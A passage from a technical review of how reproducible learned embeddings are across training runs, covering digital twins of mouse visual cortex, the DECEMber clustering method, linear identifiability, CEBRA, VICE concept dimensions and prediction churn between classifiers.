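5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one channel is left, then choose the smallest model whose accuracy has not yet begun to fall.

Between a third and a half of the channels turned out to be unnecessary. Removing the first few even improved the predictions slightly.

Pruning made the clusters noticeably more consistent only in models that already had an L1 penalty, and those models predicted less accurately even before pruning. Turishcheva and colleagues consider the adaptive readout without pruning the best compromise between consistency and accuracy.

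The model without a penalty also lost redundant channels but did not become more consistent, so exact duplicates can't be the only cause of the inconsistency. The remaining channels may still be similar enough to allow many nearly equivalent embeddings, or the three runs may have learned different functions for the same neurons.

### Tuning properties favor a different readout

Neuroscientists traditionally describe a neuron by its tuning, for example by how strongly its response depends on the orientation of a striped pattern. They can measure tuning on a digital twin without using the embedding. Experiments in living animals have repeatedly confirmed the responses that digital twins predict, but nobody had yet validated the embeddings biologically.

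Turishcheva and colleagues first found the striped patch that excites each model neuron most. To measure orientation tuning, they rotated the patch and fitted the curve A sin(2α + ϕ) + B to the responses, where α is the angle. The tuning index is A/B, so a neuron whose response varies between 2 and 6 has A = 2, B = 4 and an index of 0.5. They measured phase invariance similarly, by varying the position of the stripes. The other two indices measure how much an additional stimulus reduces the response. For cross-orientation inhibition, they added stripes at right angles to the first, and for surround suppression, they added stripes in the area around the patch. If the strongest response is 10 and the additional stimulus lowers it to 7, the index is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

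To compare two seeds, the group divides the difference between a neuron's two index values by how far its value is from the average neuron's. A score of 0 means the two runs agree perfectly, and a score of 1 means the other run's value typically estimates a neuron's value no better than the average over all neurons does.

| Readout | Correlation of predicted responses between seeds | Orientation | Phase | Cross-orientation | Surround |
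|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian, L1 penalty (γ = 50) | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Gaussian, adaptive penalty | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian, pruned, no penalty | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The last four columns show disagreement, so lower values are better. The factorized readout reproduced all four tuning properties most consistently. The adaptive penalty improved agreement between clusters and between predicted responses, but it reproduced every tuning property less consistently than the Gaussian readout with no penalty. Pruning without a penalty raised the correlation between predicted responses from 0.76 to 0.85 but did not make the tuning indices more reproducible.

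These disagreements are large. If the indices followed a bell curve with the same average and spread in both runs, a disagreement of d would correspond to a correlation of 1 − d²/2 between the runs. For orientation tuning, that gives a correlation of about 0.88 for the factorized readout and 0.67 for the adaptive one. These figures are only rough estimates, because the real indices may not follow a bell curve.

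Strong uniform regularization also pulled each neuron's responses toward their average, which flattened the tuning curves and lowered the indices for orientation tuning and suppression. The adaptive readout did this to a lesser degree. Flatter curves may account for part of the disagreement between seeds, because they leave smaller differences between neurons. If a penalty compresses the range of an index from 0.2–0.8 to 0.4–0.6, a shift of 0.1 between seeds becomes three times as large relative to that range. Reliability falls for the same reason when the items in a set are too similar.

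The adaptive readout is therefore better for grouping neurons and the factorized one for reporting orientation tuning, so neither model is simply "more stable". These results all come from one type of core and three seeds, though the group sees no reason to expect fundamentally different behavior from other cores.

Changing the core can affect what a digital twin represents even when it hardly changes how well the twin predicts neural activity. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight core architectures on recordings from three freely moving mice, with three seeds each. Architectures that predicted neural activity better also tended to support more accurate probes, with a correlation of 0.79 for a probe that classifies the orientation of stripes. But two architectures with similar prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, had probe accuracies of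 0.78 and 0.61 on that task. The second architecture's probe accuracy also varied more between seeds, with a spread of 0.09 compared with 0.02. The two architectures did equally well on a task of detecting a faint target.

### Clustering the neurons during training

In the work described so far, researchers train a model and then cluster its embeddings. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, build the clustering into the training. They call the method DECEMber, which stands for "Deep Embedding Clustering via Expectation Maximization-based refinement". Its loss is

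L = L_model + β × Σ p log(p/q).

L_model is the Poisson loss plus the adaptive penalty from the earlier study. The clustering term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all neurons and clusters, and β is its weight. q is the current probability that a neuron belongs to a cluster, and p is a sharpened version of q.

Training goes through these steps.

1. Train the model on L_model alone for a number of epochs, until it predicts the responses reasonably well.
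2. Choose the number of clusters J. Run k-means on the embeddings to find a starting center μ for each cluster, and use the variance within each cluster as its starting width along every coordinate.
3. For each batch of data, compute the probability q that each neuron belongs to each cluster. Every cluster has the shape of a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes distant points less improbable.
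4. Compute a weight u for each neuron and cluster, which reduces the influence of outliers: u = (ν + K)/(ν + d²). K is the length of the embedding, d is the neuron's distance from the center in units of the cluster's width, and ν is a constant that Nellen and colleagues set to 2.1.
5. Move each center to the weighted average of the embeddings, μ = Σ quz / Σ qu, and update its widths in a similar way from the squared distances to the center.
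6. Compute the sharpened probabilities p, and adjust the core and the embeddings by one gradient step on L.

Steps 3 to 5 are one round of expectation maximization (EM), a standard way to fit clusters. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and three neurons at 1, 2 and 9 certainly belong to a cluster with center 1.5 and width 1. The weights u are 1.32 for the first two neurons and 0.05 for the third, so the center moves to 1.65, whereas an ordinary average would have moved it to 4.

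To sharpen the probabilities in step 6, the method squares each q, divides the square by the cluster's total membership f, and rescales each neuron's results to add up to 1. If two clusters are equally large, a neuron with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets targets of 0.64/0.68 = 0.94 and 0.06. Training then moves its embedding toward the first cluster. Dividing by f keeps large clusters from dominating. If one cluster has 2,000 neurons and the other has 500, a neuron with equal probabilities gets targets of 0.2 for the larger cluster and 0.8 for the smaller.

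### How the simpler loss collapses

DECEMber adapts deep embedding clustering (DEC), an older method developed for autoencoder representations. DEC uses the same sharpened targets, but gives every cluster a fixed width of 1 and updates the centers by gradient descent on the clustering loss.

That loss has a trivial minimum where all J centers coincide. Every neuron is then equally far from all the centers, so every q is 1/J. All clusters also have the same total membership, so squaring and rescaling the q values makes every p equal to 1/J. Each term p log(p/q) is therefore zero. A Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be negative, so no other arrangement has a lower loss, although this one contains no information about the neurons.

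DEC normally avoids this minimum because its clusters start far enough apart. But in a model of neurons, the responses fix the size of the weights, and the clusters can be very close together compared with a width of 1. Nellen and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,500 artificial neurons that each had 30 weights. For 2,000 of them, every weight was within 1/300 of 1, and for the other 500, every weight was within 1/120 of 1.5. The two groups do not overlap, but the squared distance between their centers is 30 × 0.5² = 7.5, so DEC's formula gives a neuron at the first center a probability of only 1/(1 + 1/8.5) = 0.89 for its own group.

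When the group trained on the clustering loss alone, DEC's centers merged after a few iterations and nearly all neurons ended up in one cluster. DECEMber adjusted the cluster widths to the data, assigned every neuron correctly and moved its centers toward the true values. Its loss still has a trivial minimum of zero, where all clusters have the same center and width. But training is much less likely to reach it, because the EM step fits the centers to the embeddings instead of moving them to lower the clustering loss.

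### Known cell types in the marmoset retina

Nellen and colleagues first tested the method on retinal cells from marmosets, where distinct types are well established. They trained on 235 cells from one retina and evaluated the 145 that had a type label: 78 midget-OFF, 40 parasol-OFF, 22 large-OFF and 5 ON cells. Across three seeds, DECEMber's clusterings had an ARI of 0.96. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was about 0.81. Clustering the ordinary model's embeddings after training, with either k-means or a Gaussian mixture model, gave less consistent results.

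The comparison with the labels is more convincing evidence than the ARI that the method found all four types. The clusters matched the labels almost perfectly, and the method separated even the 5 ON cells. The ARI alone would not show this, because so few pairs involve the ON cells. If one run put them in the same cluster as the 22 large-OFF cells and another run kept them apart, the ARI between the two runs would still be 0.98.

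However, the labels are not fully independent evidence, because they come from another clustering, in which an algorithm grouped the cells by their receptive fields and firing patterns. The ARI also excludes the 90 unlabeled cells, so agreement across all cells could be lower if these are the hardest to classify. In a second retina, with 38 parasol-OFF and 35 parasol-ON cells, all three methods recovered the two types perfectly, so DECEMber's additional loss made no difference.

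It is also unclear whether the three marmoset runs were fully independent. Nellen and colleagues trained the ordinary model with three seeds, then "continued training the model with our clustering loss, again using three seeds". Each run may have continued from its own pretrained model, or all three from the same one. If they shared a pretrained model, they began with identical embeddings, and the 0.96 does not show how the result varies when someone retrains the network from scratch. For the mouse cortex, the paper states that the three seeds correspond to three different models.

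### No preferred number of types in mouse V1

For the mouse cortex, the group used the Sensorium recordings and varied the number of clusters from 5 to 60 in steps of 5. The ARI between seeds was roughly twice as high with DECEMber as with clustering the ordinary model's embeddings after training. DECEMber was about as consistent as the earlier model with adaptive regularization and predicted responses slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.395 instead of 0.381. It also did not need a core with built-in rotations or the shifting of embeddings that such a core requires.

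The ARI did not peak at any number of clusters. If there were exactly 20 types, for example, it should peak at 20 clusters, because every run could find the same solution. With fewer clusters the method would have to merge some types, and with more it would have to split some, and different runs would probably choose different ones. Nellen and colleagues take the missing peak as evidence that mouse V1 probably has no discrete functional types and that its excitatory neurons vary continuously. They cite studies of the neurons' shapes and electrical properties that also found no clear boundaries.

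Increasing β made the clusters look more distinct on two-dimensional maps. Above 10⁴, however, the predictions began to worsen and the ARI stopped improving, so the maps showed more structure without the runs agreeing any better, as with the strong L1 penalty. The group suspects that such high values of β erased real differences between neurons.

Clustering noise accounts for much of the disagreement between training runs when there are many clusters. The group kept one trained V1 model fixed and reclustered its embeddings with different seeds for the Gaussian mixture model. Agreement fell as the number of clusters grew. Above 25 clusters, these repetitions agreed about as well as separately trained DECEMber models did with each other, so refit noise alone was about as large as DECEMber's total variation between runs. Separately trained ordinary models agreed even less.

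Some of DECEMber's advantage over the baseline could come from a steadier clustering procedure instead of better embeddings. Besides changing the embeddings, DECEMber gives the clusters a different shape and updates them after every batch over many epochs. Fitting the same t-distributions to the ordinary model's embeddings, with the same number of updates, would separate the two effects.

The method also improved agreement on mouse retina and on macaque visual area V4, where the ARI doubled. Prediction accuracy hardly changed. On mouse retina, the gain was smaller for models with fewer neurons. The V4 clusters did not fully match the 12 groups that other researchers had proposed, but nobody has confirmed those groups with independent biological measurements.

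### Finding types or creating them

A loss that rewards clustering can create clusters among neurons that have no distinct types. Suppose ten neurons lie along a line at positions 1 through 10, and the method is set to form two clusters. The loss pulls neurons 1 to 5 toward a center near 3 and neurons 6 to 10 toward a center near 8. This opens a gap between neurons 5 and 6, even though they were as similar as any other neighbors. Every seed would probably split the neurons at the same place, so the ARI between runs could be 1 even though the neurons have no distinct types.

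Nellen and colleagues answer this concern by treating the method as a "model-driven hypothesis test". If distinct types exist, a bias toward clusters should improve the predictions, the structure of the embeddings or the agreement between runs, whereas if they don't exist, the bias conflicts with the data. In the example, neurons 5 and 6 respond similarly to images, so moving their embeddings apart makes the model predict at least one of them less well. The Poisson loss penalizes this, so a large β can separate the embeddings only by making predictions less accurate.

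The results from marmoset retina and mouse V1 fit this reasoning. In the retina, the clusters matched known types and the predictions remained good. In V1, no number of clusters stood out, and stronger clustering made the predictions worse. Agreement between runs had doubled, but the group interprets this as a sign of meaningful local structure in the embeddings, such as denser regions of neurons without sharp borders between them, and not as proof that V1 has distinct types.

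The test is less conclusive than the contrast between the marmoset and V1 results suggests. Its stated criterion counts better agreement as evidence for types, and agreement did improve in V1. The conclusion about V1 depends instead on a second criterion, that agreement did not peak at any particular number of clusters. The marmoset experiment does not show that this criterion works, because it fixed the number of clusters at four to match the known types. Running the method on the marmoset cells with 2 to 10 clusters would show whether agreement is highest at four. In V1, clustering noise, which grows with the number of clusters, could also hide a faint peak.

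Falling accuracy is not specific evidence against types either, because cells of one type still differ somewhat. A large enough β would presumably erase useful differences in the retina too. It would be more informative to compare how much accuracy the models of each tissue lose for the same gain in separation.

A control with artificial neurons could show how much agreement the loss produces by itself. Researchers could simulate one population with known types and another that varies continuously, give both the same number of neurons and the same noise as the mouse recordings, and train DECEMber on each with several seeds. If the ARI also doubled in the continuous population, the improvement in V1 would be little evidence that mouse neurons form distinct types. Nellen and colleagues demonstrated the collapse with artificial neurons that all belonged to one of two well-separated groups, so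 they could show that the method finds real clusters but not how it behaves when there are none.

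## Contrastive and concept embeddings designed to be reproducible

In the models of visual cortex, redundant channels let training give the same neuron many different embeddings. Some other models have a property called *linear identifiability*, which provably limits this variation. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every possible answer, a single linear map turns one model's representation into the other's.

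### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the result for models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers and give every possible answer y a vector g(y) of the same length. The probability of an answer is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, with the output weights of each class as g(y). So do language models such as GPT-2, where y is the next token.

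The theorem requires a *diversity condition*, which is that the same M pairs of answers have linearly independent differences g(y_A) − g(y_B) in each model. This takes at least M + 1 different answers. The proof has four steps.

1. Divide the probabilities of two answers. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(y_A) − g(y_B))ᵀf(x).
2. Do the same for the second model, with vectors f′ and g′. The probabilities are equal, so the log ratios are too.
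3. Collect these equations for M pairs of answers. With the differences as the columns of two matrices L and L′, they become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
4. The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. The matrix A does not depend on x, so the same map works for every input.

Suppose the photo app has two hidden units and three classes: animal, plant and vehicle. Their class vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one run and (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) in another. A photo with features (1, 2) in the first run has log ratios of 1 for plant against animal and 2 for vehicle against animal. The second run must give the same ratios, so 2f′₁ = 1 and f′₁ + f′₂ = 2, and its features can only be (0.5, 1.5). The same reasoning gives f′₁ = f₁/2 and f′₂ = f₂ − f₁/2 for any photo. If the only classes were animal and plant, only the first equation would remain, and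 f′₂ could be anything.

A linear probe can compensate for a map of this kind, so for every probe on the first run there is a probe on the second that gives each photo exactly the same reading. Distances and angles can differ between the runs, because A can stretch and shear as well as rotate. A cluster analysis could therefore differ between two runs that satisfy the theorem, and Procrustes alignment might not fully align them.

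### Which networks the theorem covers

GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens and its smallest version has 768 features, so it has far more answers than the condition needs. Li and Ni's image classifiers do not meet the condition because they have 512 features but at most 100 classes. Equal probabilities would therefore fix at most 99 combinations of features. A rotation still brought the reliability of their coordinates to 0.81, so the architecture or the training, not this theorem, must explain most of that agreement.

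The theorem also applies only to the features that feed into the output. Researchers usually fit probes and sparse autoencoders to middle layers, where identifiability is still an open problem.

Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to test how close the representations of two trained networks come to being linearly related. CCA finds the linear combinations of each network's features that correlate most strongly with each other. The average correlation is 1 if a linear map connects the two representations and 0 if they are unrelated. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, they trained two networks on labels generated by a third network with the same architecture. The average correlation rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

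The group trained networks on CIFAR-10 to recognize which bottom half of a photo belongs to a given top half, using a patch from each half. Pairs of networks became more similar as training data increased and as layers widened from 64 to 8,192 units. Four published GPT-2 models were more alike in the last layer than in three earlier layers, but they differ in size, so this is little evidence of how models vary between seeds.

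### Nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Two training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the conclusion does not hold even approximately when the probabilities are only close, if closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the loss that classifiers minimize.

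The reason is that the proof uses log ratios, and these can differ greatly between two models when both give the answers being compared very low probabilities. Suppose one model gives a photo the probabilities 0.9998 for cat, 0.00015 for dog and 0.00005 for truck, and a second model swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0001. But the log ratio of dog to truck is 1.1 in the first model and −1.1 in the second, so the two models place the photo differently relative to dogs and trucks.

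Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction.

1. Give all class vectors the same length ρ but different directions, and place the features of each class's images in a cluster near its class vector.
2. Build a second model in which the classes trade places, each taking its cluster along.
3. Increase ρ and leave the features where they are. Both models become more certain of the same answers, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

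For some trades, no linear map can turn one arrangement of clusters into the other, however large ρ becomes. So two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated representations.

The group found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only two features. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is good evidence that equally accurate networks can arrange their classes differently, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Two features also leave little room for ten classes. With hundreds of features, placing some clusters next to each other might not require moving others apart.

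### A measure of closeness that gives a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues propose another measure, the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance, which counts differences in small probabilities. Its main ingredient, for an answer y, is the standard deviation across inputs of

log p(y|x) / ψ − log p′(y|x) / ψ′.

Here ψ is the standard deviation, again across inputs, of the log ratio between y and a fixed reference answer in the first model, and ψ′ is the same for the second model. The LLV distance takes the largest such value over the answers. It also includes a matching term with inputs and answers swapped, and two small terms that make it a proper distance.

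The dissimilarity score compares the log ratios Lᵀf(x) of the two representations. It is 0 if the two sets of log ratios match after rotation and rescaling, and 1 if they are unrelated. If the LLV distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. The table shows the results for the construction with traded classes.

| Length of class vectors ρ | KL divergence | LLV distance | Mean canonical correlation |
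|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.318 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.317 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.317 | 0.0010 |

The LLV distance stays large, as expected. But the guarantee applies only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two features and 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks had an LLV distance of about 1.55, far too large for the guarantee to apply. In a simple artificial task with 20 seeds per width, widening the layers from 16 to 256 units lowered both the average LLV distance and the dissimilarity. Larger networks may therefore come closer to the theorem's conclusion without a special objective.

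### CEBRA and its contrastive loss

Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, designed a method for neuroscience around linear identifiability. CEBRA compresses the activity of many recorded neurons into a few numbers per moment. It learns from pairs of moments, with the loss

−ψ(x, y₊) + log Σ exp ψ(x, yᵢ),

where ψ is the similarity of two embeddings divided by a constant τ, called the temperature. The moment y₊ should resemble the reference moment x, and the moments yᵢ are random comparisons. If the similarities are 0.9 for y₊ and 0.1 and −0.5 for two comparisons, and τ is 1, the loss is −0.9 + 0.54 = −0.36. If the similarity to y₊ drops to 0.2, the loss rises to 0.34.

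The user decides what counts as a matching moment. In CEBRA's time mode, y₊ is a moment shortly before or after x. In its behavior mode, CEBRA chooses y₊ using an auxiliary variable, such as the animal's position. It draws a change in position that the animal made over a short interval, adds it to the position at x, and picks the moment when the animal's position was closest to the result.

Placing all moments at the same point gives a contrastive loss of log n for n comparisons, about the same as scattering them at random. This loss therefore does not reward collapse, unlike the clustering loss, whose centers could merge.

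CEBRA's loss has the form that Roeder and colleagues analyzed. Schneider and colleagues conclude that two models trained to full convergence on the same data will agree up to a linear map if the embeddings vary in enough directions. Recovering the true variables behind the neural activity requires more assumptions, for example that the recording evenly covers all the values those variables can take.

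Full convergence is a strong condition, given what Nielsen and colleagues proved, but CEBRA usually scales every embedding to length 1, which should help. Similarities then lie between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 1, no comparison can be more than e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another. The construction with traded classes needs probabilities close to zero, which this limit rules out. A lower temperature raises the limit, so it gives less protection.

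### Scoring CEBRA's consistency

Schneider and colleagues compare runs by fitting a linear regression from one run's embedding to another's and reporting R², the share of variance that the regression explains. Ten runs give 90 comparisons because each pair is fit in both directions. The theorem allows embeddings from different runs to differ by a linear transformation, which the regression accounts for, so R² should be 1 if the theorem's conclusion holds exactly.

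The group first used artificial data in which two hidden variables drove 100 simulated neurons. It ran CEBRA and three other methods 100 times each and measured how well a linear regression on each embedding recovered the hidden variables, scored by R². CEBRA scored significantly higher than the other methods. The test statistic, F(3, 396) = 278, implies that the choice of method accounted for about 68% of the variance in the scores, but it does not show how close CEBRA's R² came to 1.

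The main real dataset contains recordings of 48 to 120 hippocampal neurons in each of four rats running back and forth on a 1.6-meter track. CEBRA's embeddings agreed better between runs than those of the competing methods, and its agreement scores varied less. Its embeddings also agreed better between rats, with F(5, 67) = 28, which again corresponds to about 68% of the variance. The group averaged the embeddings within 100 stretches of track for each running direction before comparing rats. Averaging removes much of the moment-to-moment noise, so those R² values describe average positions and would overstate the agreement at single moments.

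The group chose settings for its own method and the competing ones partly because they gave consistent results. This keeps the comparison reasonably fair, but a user with default settings might see less agreement.

In behavior mode, some of the agreement comes from the labels. Every run receives the same positions, and the loss rewards embeddings from which position is easy to read, so two runs could agree on position and little else. Two results suggest that the labels are not the only source of agreement. The embeddings from time mode, which uses no positions, had a similar loop shape. When the group shuffled the positions before training, the median error in decoding the rat's position from the embedding rose from 5.8 to 44.7 centimeters, so labels unrelated to the neural activity did not produce a map of the track.

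### Making attribution maps identifiable

An embedding can be unique even when the explanation of how the network computes it is not. Suppose a hidden variable z drives two neurons, so that both have activity z, and a third neuron's activity is constant. A network can recover z, up to an added constant, with the weights (1, 0, 5) on the three neurons or with (0.5, 0.5, 0). With the first set of weights, an *attribution map*, which lists how much each neuron matters to the embedding, would give the constant neuron a nonzero score and the second neuron a score of zero.

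*Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an extension called xCEBRA, which penalizes the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to each neuron's activity. In the example, the squared weights add up to 26 for (1, 0, 5) and to 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5, 0), the lowest possible value. A squared penalty has a single minimum here, unlike the L1 penalty in the models of visual cortex, which left a tie between such solutions.

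The Jacobian describes how the neurons determine the embedding. The method then computes its pseudo-inverse to estimate how the hidden variables drive the neurons. For the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the pseudo-inverse is (1, 1, 0), which exactly matches the neurons' true responses to z. For (1, 0, 5), it is about (0.04, 0, 0.19), which is badly wrong.

The theory in the xCEBRA paper concerns which entries of the true map are zero, meaning which neurons a hidden variable does not affect. Researchers can check the accuracy of an estimated map only on artificial data, because nobody knows the true map for a real recording.

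### Concept dimensions from human judgments

Cognitive scientists use embeddings to describe how people think about objects. In one common task, people see three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and pick the odd one out. The SPoSE method gives each object a vector of nonnegative numbers. It predicts that people are most likely to keep together the pair with the largest dot product, with probabilities in the same exponential form as above. Researchers then name the dimensions, for example "food" or "made of metal", by looking at the objects with the highest values.

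Dot products do not change when all vectors rotate together, so the judgments alone do not determine the axes. SPoSE narrows the choice of axes by forbidding negative values and adding an L1 penalty, but different rotations can still have the same penalty. For example, two objects at (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a total penalty of 6. Rotating both vectors until the first lies on an axis gives (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34), with a penalty of 5.37. Rotating them the other way until the second lies on an axis gives different values, (1.34, 1.79) and (0, 2.24), with the same penalty.

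*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) replaces the L1 penalty with a *spike-and-slab prior*, a mixture of a narrow bell curve around zero, for objects to which a dimension doesn't apply, and a wide one, for objects to which it does. With the default settings, raising a value from 0 to 1 adds 2.1 to the loss and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 1.5, whereas an L1 penalty adds the same amount for both steps. VICE also learns an uncertainty for every value. It drops any dimension in which five or fewer objects have values that are confidently above zero, and stops training when the number of dimensions has not changed for 500 epochs.

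The group trained both methods from 20 random initializations on judgments about 1,854 objects (the THINGS collection), 2,372 adjectives and 36 foods. It matched each dimension with the most similar one in each of the other 19 runs and counted the dimension as reproducible if the correlation was above 0.8. The second-to-last column gives the share of reproducible dimensions multiplied by the average number of dimensions.

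| Data and method | Dimensions | Share reproducible | Number reproducible | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, VICE | 44 | 87.0% | 38 | 0.638 |
| THINGS, SPoSE | 52 | 81.3% | 42 | 0.637 |
| Adjectives, VICE | 21 | 76.8% | 16 | 0.559 |
| Adjectives, SPoSE | 22 | 71.6% | 16 | 0.562 |
| Foods, VICE | 5 | 87.4% | 4 | 0.693 |
| Foods, SPoSE | 16 | 62.9% | 10 | 0.698 |

VICE's share was significantly higher for THINGS and foods but not for adjectives. Prediction accuracy was practically the same throughout.

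However, VICE did not find more reproducible dimensions than SPoSE in any of the three datasets, and for foods it found fewer than half as many. Much of the gain seems to come from leaving out dimensions that do not reappear across training runs, as with the weight penalty on sparse autoencoders. Leaving them out is useful to a researcher who wants to interpret every dimension, especially since they did not measurably improve the predictions. But the gain does not show that the new prior makes any particular dimension more stable. Applying VICE's rule for dropping dimensions to SPoSE would help separate the effect of dropping dimensions from any effect of the prior on stability.

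VICE has a clearer advantage over SPoSE when data are scarce. With 5% of the THINGS judgments, SPoSE predicted only slightly better than guessing, and with 10% its accuracy varied widely between seeds and data samples. VICE predicted significantly better in both cases, and its accuracy varied little. Muttenthaler and colleagues prove a bound on the error for new judgments but do not prove that the best embedding is unique, so the evidence that VICE is reproducible comes from these experiments.

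### Choosing the most reproducible of 32 runs

In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used VICE to compare people with VGG-16, an image classifier. They had 4.7 million human judgments and generated 20 million for the network by comparing its features for three images at a time. They ran VICE with 32 seeds and kept one run, rather than changing the objective again.

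1. Split the objects into two halves.
2. For each dimension of a run, use the first half to find the most correlated dimension in each of the other runs.
3. Compute the correlation of each matched pair on the second half. This prevents a match that arose by chance from raising the score.
4. Average the correlations over all dimensions, after a transformation (Fisher's z) that gives more weight to differences near 1.
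5. Keep the run with the highest average.

The chosen embeddings had 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. The human dimensions mostly reflected meaning, such as being an animal, while more of the network's dimensions reflected visual properties such as roundness.

Selecting the most reproducible run is a sensible way to avoid publishing an unusual one, but it does not reduce the variation between runs. Suppose five runs give an object the values 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on some dimension. The standard deviation is 2.2 whichever run is reported, and another laboratory that trains once could still get 2 or 8. The selected run's reproducibility score also overstates what a new run would achieve, because it is the highest of 32.

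Training 32 runs and selecting one could give steadier results than training a single run. The most central of 32 values varies much less than a random one when only one number is measured, but a single run is unlikely to be central on all 68 dimensions at once. If the noise were independent across dimensions, equally strong in each and normally distributed, the run nearest the overall average would typically have about two thirds of an ordinary run's noise variance. Averaging all 32 runs after matching their dimensions would leave about 3%. Repeating the procedure with 32 new seeds and comparing the two selected runs would measure the remaining variation.

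The 32 seeds also cover only refit noise, because Mahner and colleagues reran the embedding method on a single pretrained VGG-16. A dimension that appears in all 32 runs could therefore be missing from a VGG-16 trained with another seed. They found the same preference for visual properties in four other networks, which suggests that this overall result does not depend on one training run, but this does not test individual dimensions. The number of dimensions can also change with the amount of data. VICE found 44 dimensions from about 1.5 million human judgments about the same 1,854 objects, and 68 from 4.7 million.

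## Training one network to agree with another

A network can be trained to agree with another network by adding a term to the loss that rewards agreement in either their predictions or their features. This is a more direct approach than choosing the most reproducible of 32 runs, which leaves the runs as different as before.

### Churn between image classifiers

*Churn* is the share of inputs for which two runs predict different classes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports that CIFAR-100 classifiers with 73.3% accuracy disagreed on 26.8% of the test photos. Churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, which is the counterpart for classes of the earlier bound on disagreement. Here that sum is 53.5%, about twice the observed churn.

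Two networks can predict different classes for a photo only if the distance between their probabilities exceeds the smaller of their margins. A network's margin is the probability of its most probable class minus that of the runner-up. The distance is the absolute difference between the two networks' probabilities for each class, summed over all classes. For example, if one network gives cat 0.55 and dog 0.45 and the other gives the reverse, both margins are 0.1 and the distance is 0.2. Training can therefore reduce churn by widening the margins or by shrinking the distance.

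An entropy penalty widens the margins. The loss becomes

(1 − α) × L + α × H, with H = −Σ p log p,

where L is the usual classification loss and p lists the predicted probabilities. H is 0.69 for the probabilities (0.55, 0.45) and 0.33 for (0.9, 0.1), so a network can lower the penalty by becoming more certain, whether or not it is right. Each network still trains alone, so nothing makes two runs become certain of the same class.

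*Co-distillation* shrinks the distance. It trains two networks with different initial weights at the same time, using the loss

L(w₁) + L(w₂) + β × average of [KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) + KL(p₂ ‖ p₁)],

and keeps one of them. Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeated each method ten times.

| Churn (%) | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty | Co-distillation | Both | Accuracy, ordinary and co-distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
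| CIFAR-10 | 5.72 | 5.59 | 4.29 | 4.21 | 93.97, 94.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.77 | 26.55 | 17.70 | 17.09 | 73.26, 76.58 |
| ImageNet | 15.22 | 14.92 | 11.45 | 11.05 | 76.00, 76.74 |
| iNaturalist | 26.99 | 25.84 | 21.73 | 20.97 | 60.97, 61.59 |
| SVHN | 14.30 | 14.12 | 8.49 | 7.79 | 87.16, 89.61 |

The entropy penalty alone did little to reduce churn. Weight decay, which most engineers already use, reduced it far more on CIFAR-10, from 8.4% to 5.7%. The penalty also made the predicted probabilities less reliable. On CIFAR-100, it increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.2 to 17.4 percentage points, while co-distillation reduced the gap to 11.4.

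The co-distillation figures compare networks from different pairs, trained separately, so the method does more than make the two networks in a pair match. This is probably because each network moves toward a compromise between two sets of random choices, which removes some of its own noise, much as averaging would.

Some of the extra agreement consists of shared mistakes. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, when one network was wrong, a network from another run gave the same wrong answer 31% of the time with ordinary training and 54% with co-distillation. Given the error rates, this means that identical wrong answers rose from about 8% to about 13% of all test photos, even though accuracy improved.

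### When the training data change too

In many scientific projects, new measurements arrive between training runs. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) imitated this on nine chemistry datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. They trained each network on a new bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the original data and equal to it in size. Between two runs, accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but the two networks predicted different classes for 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules or materials.

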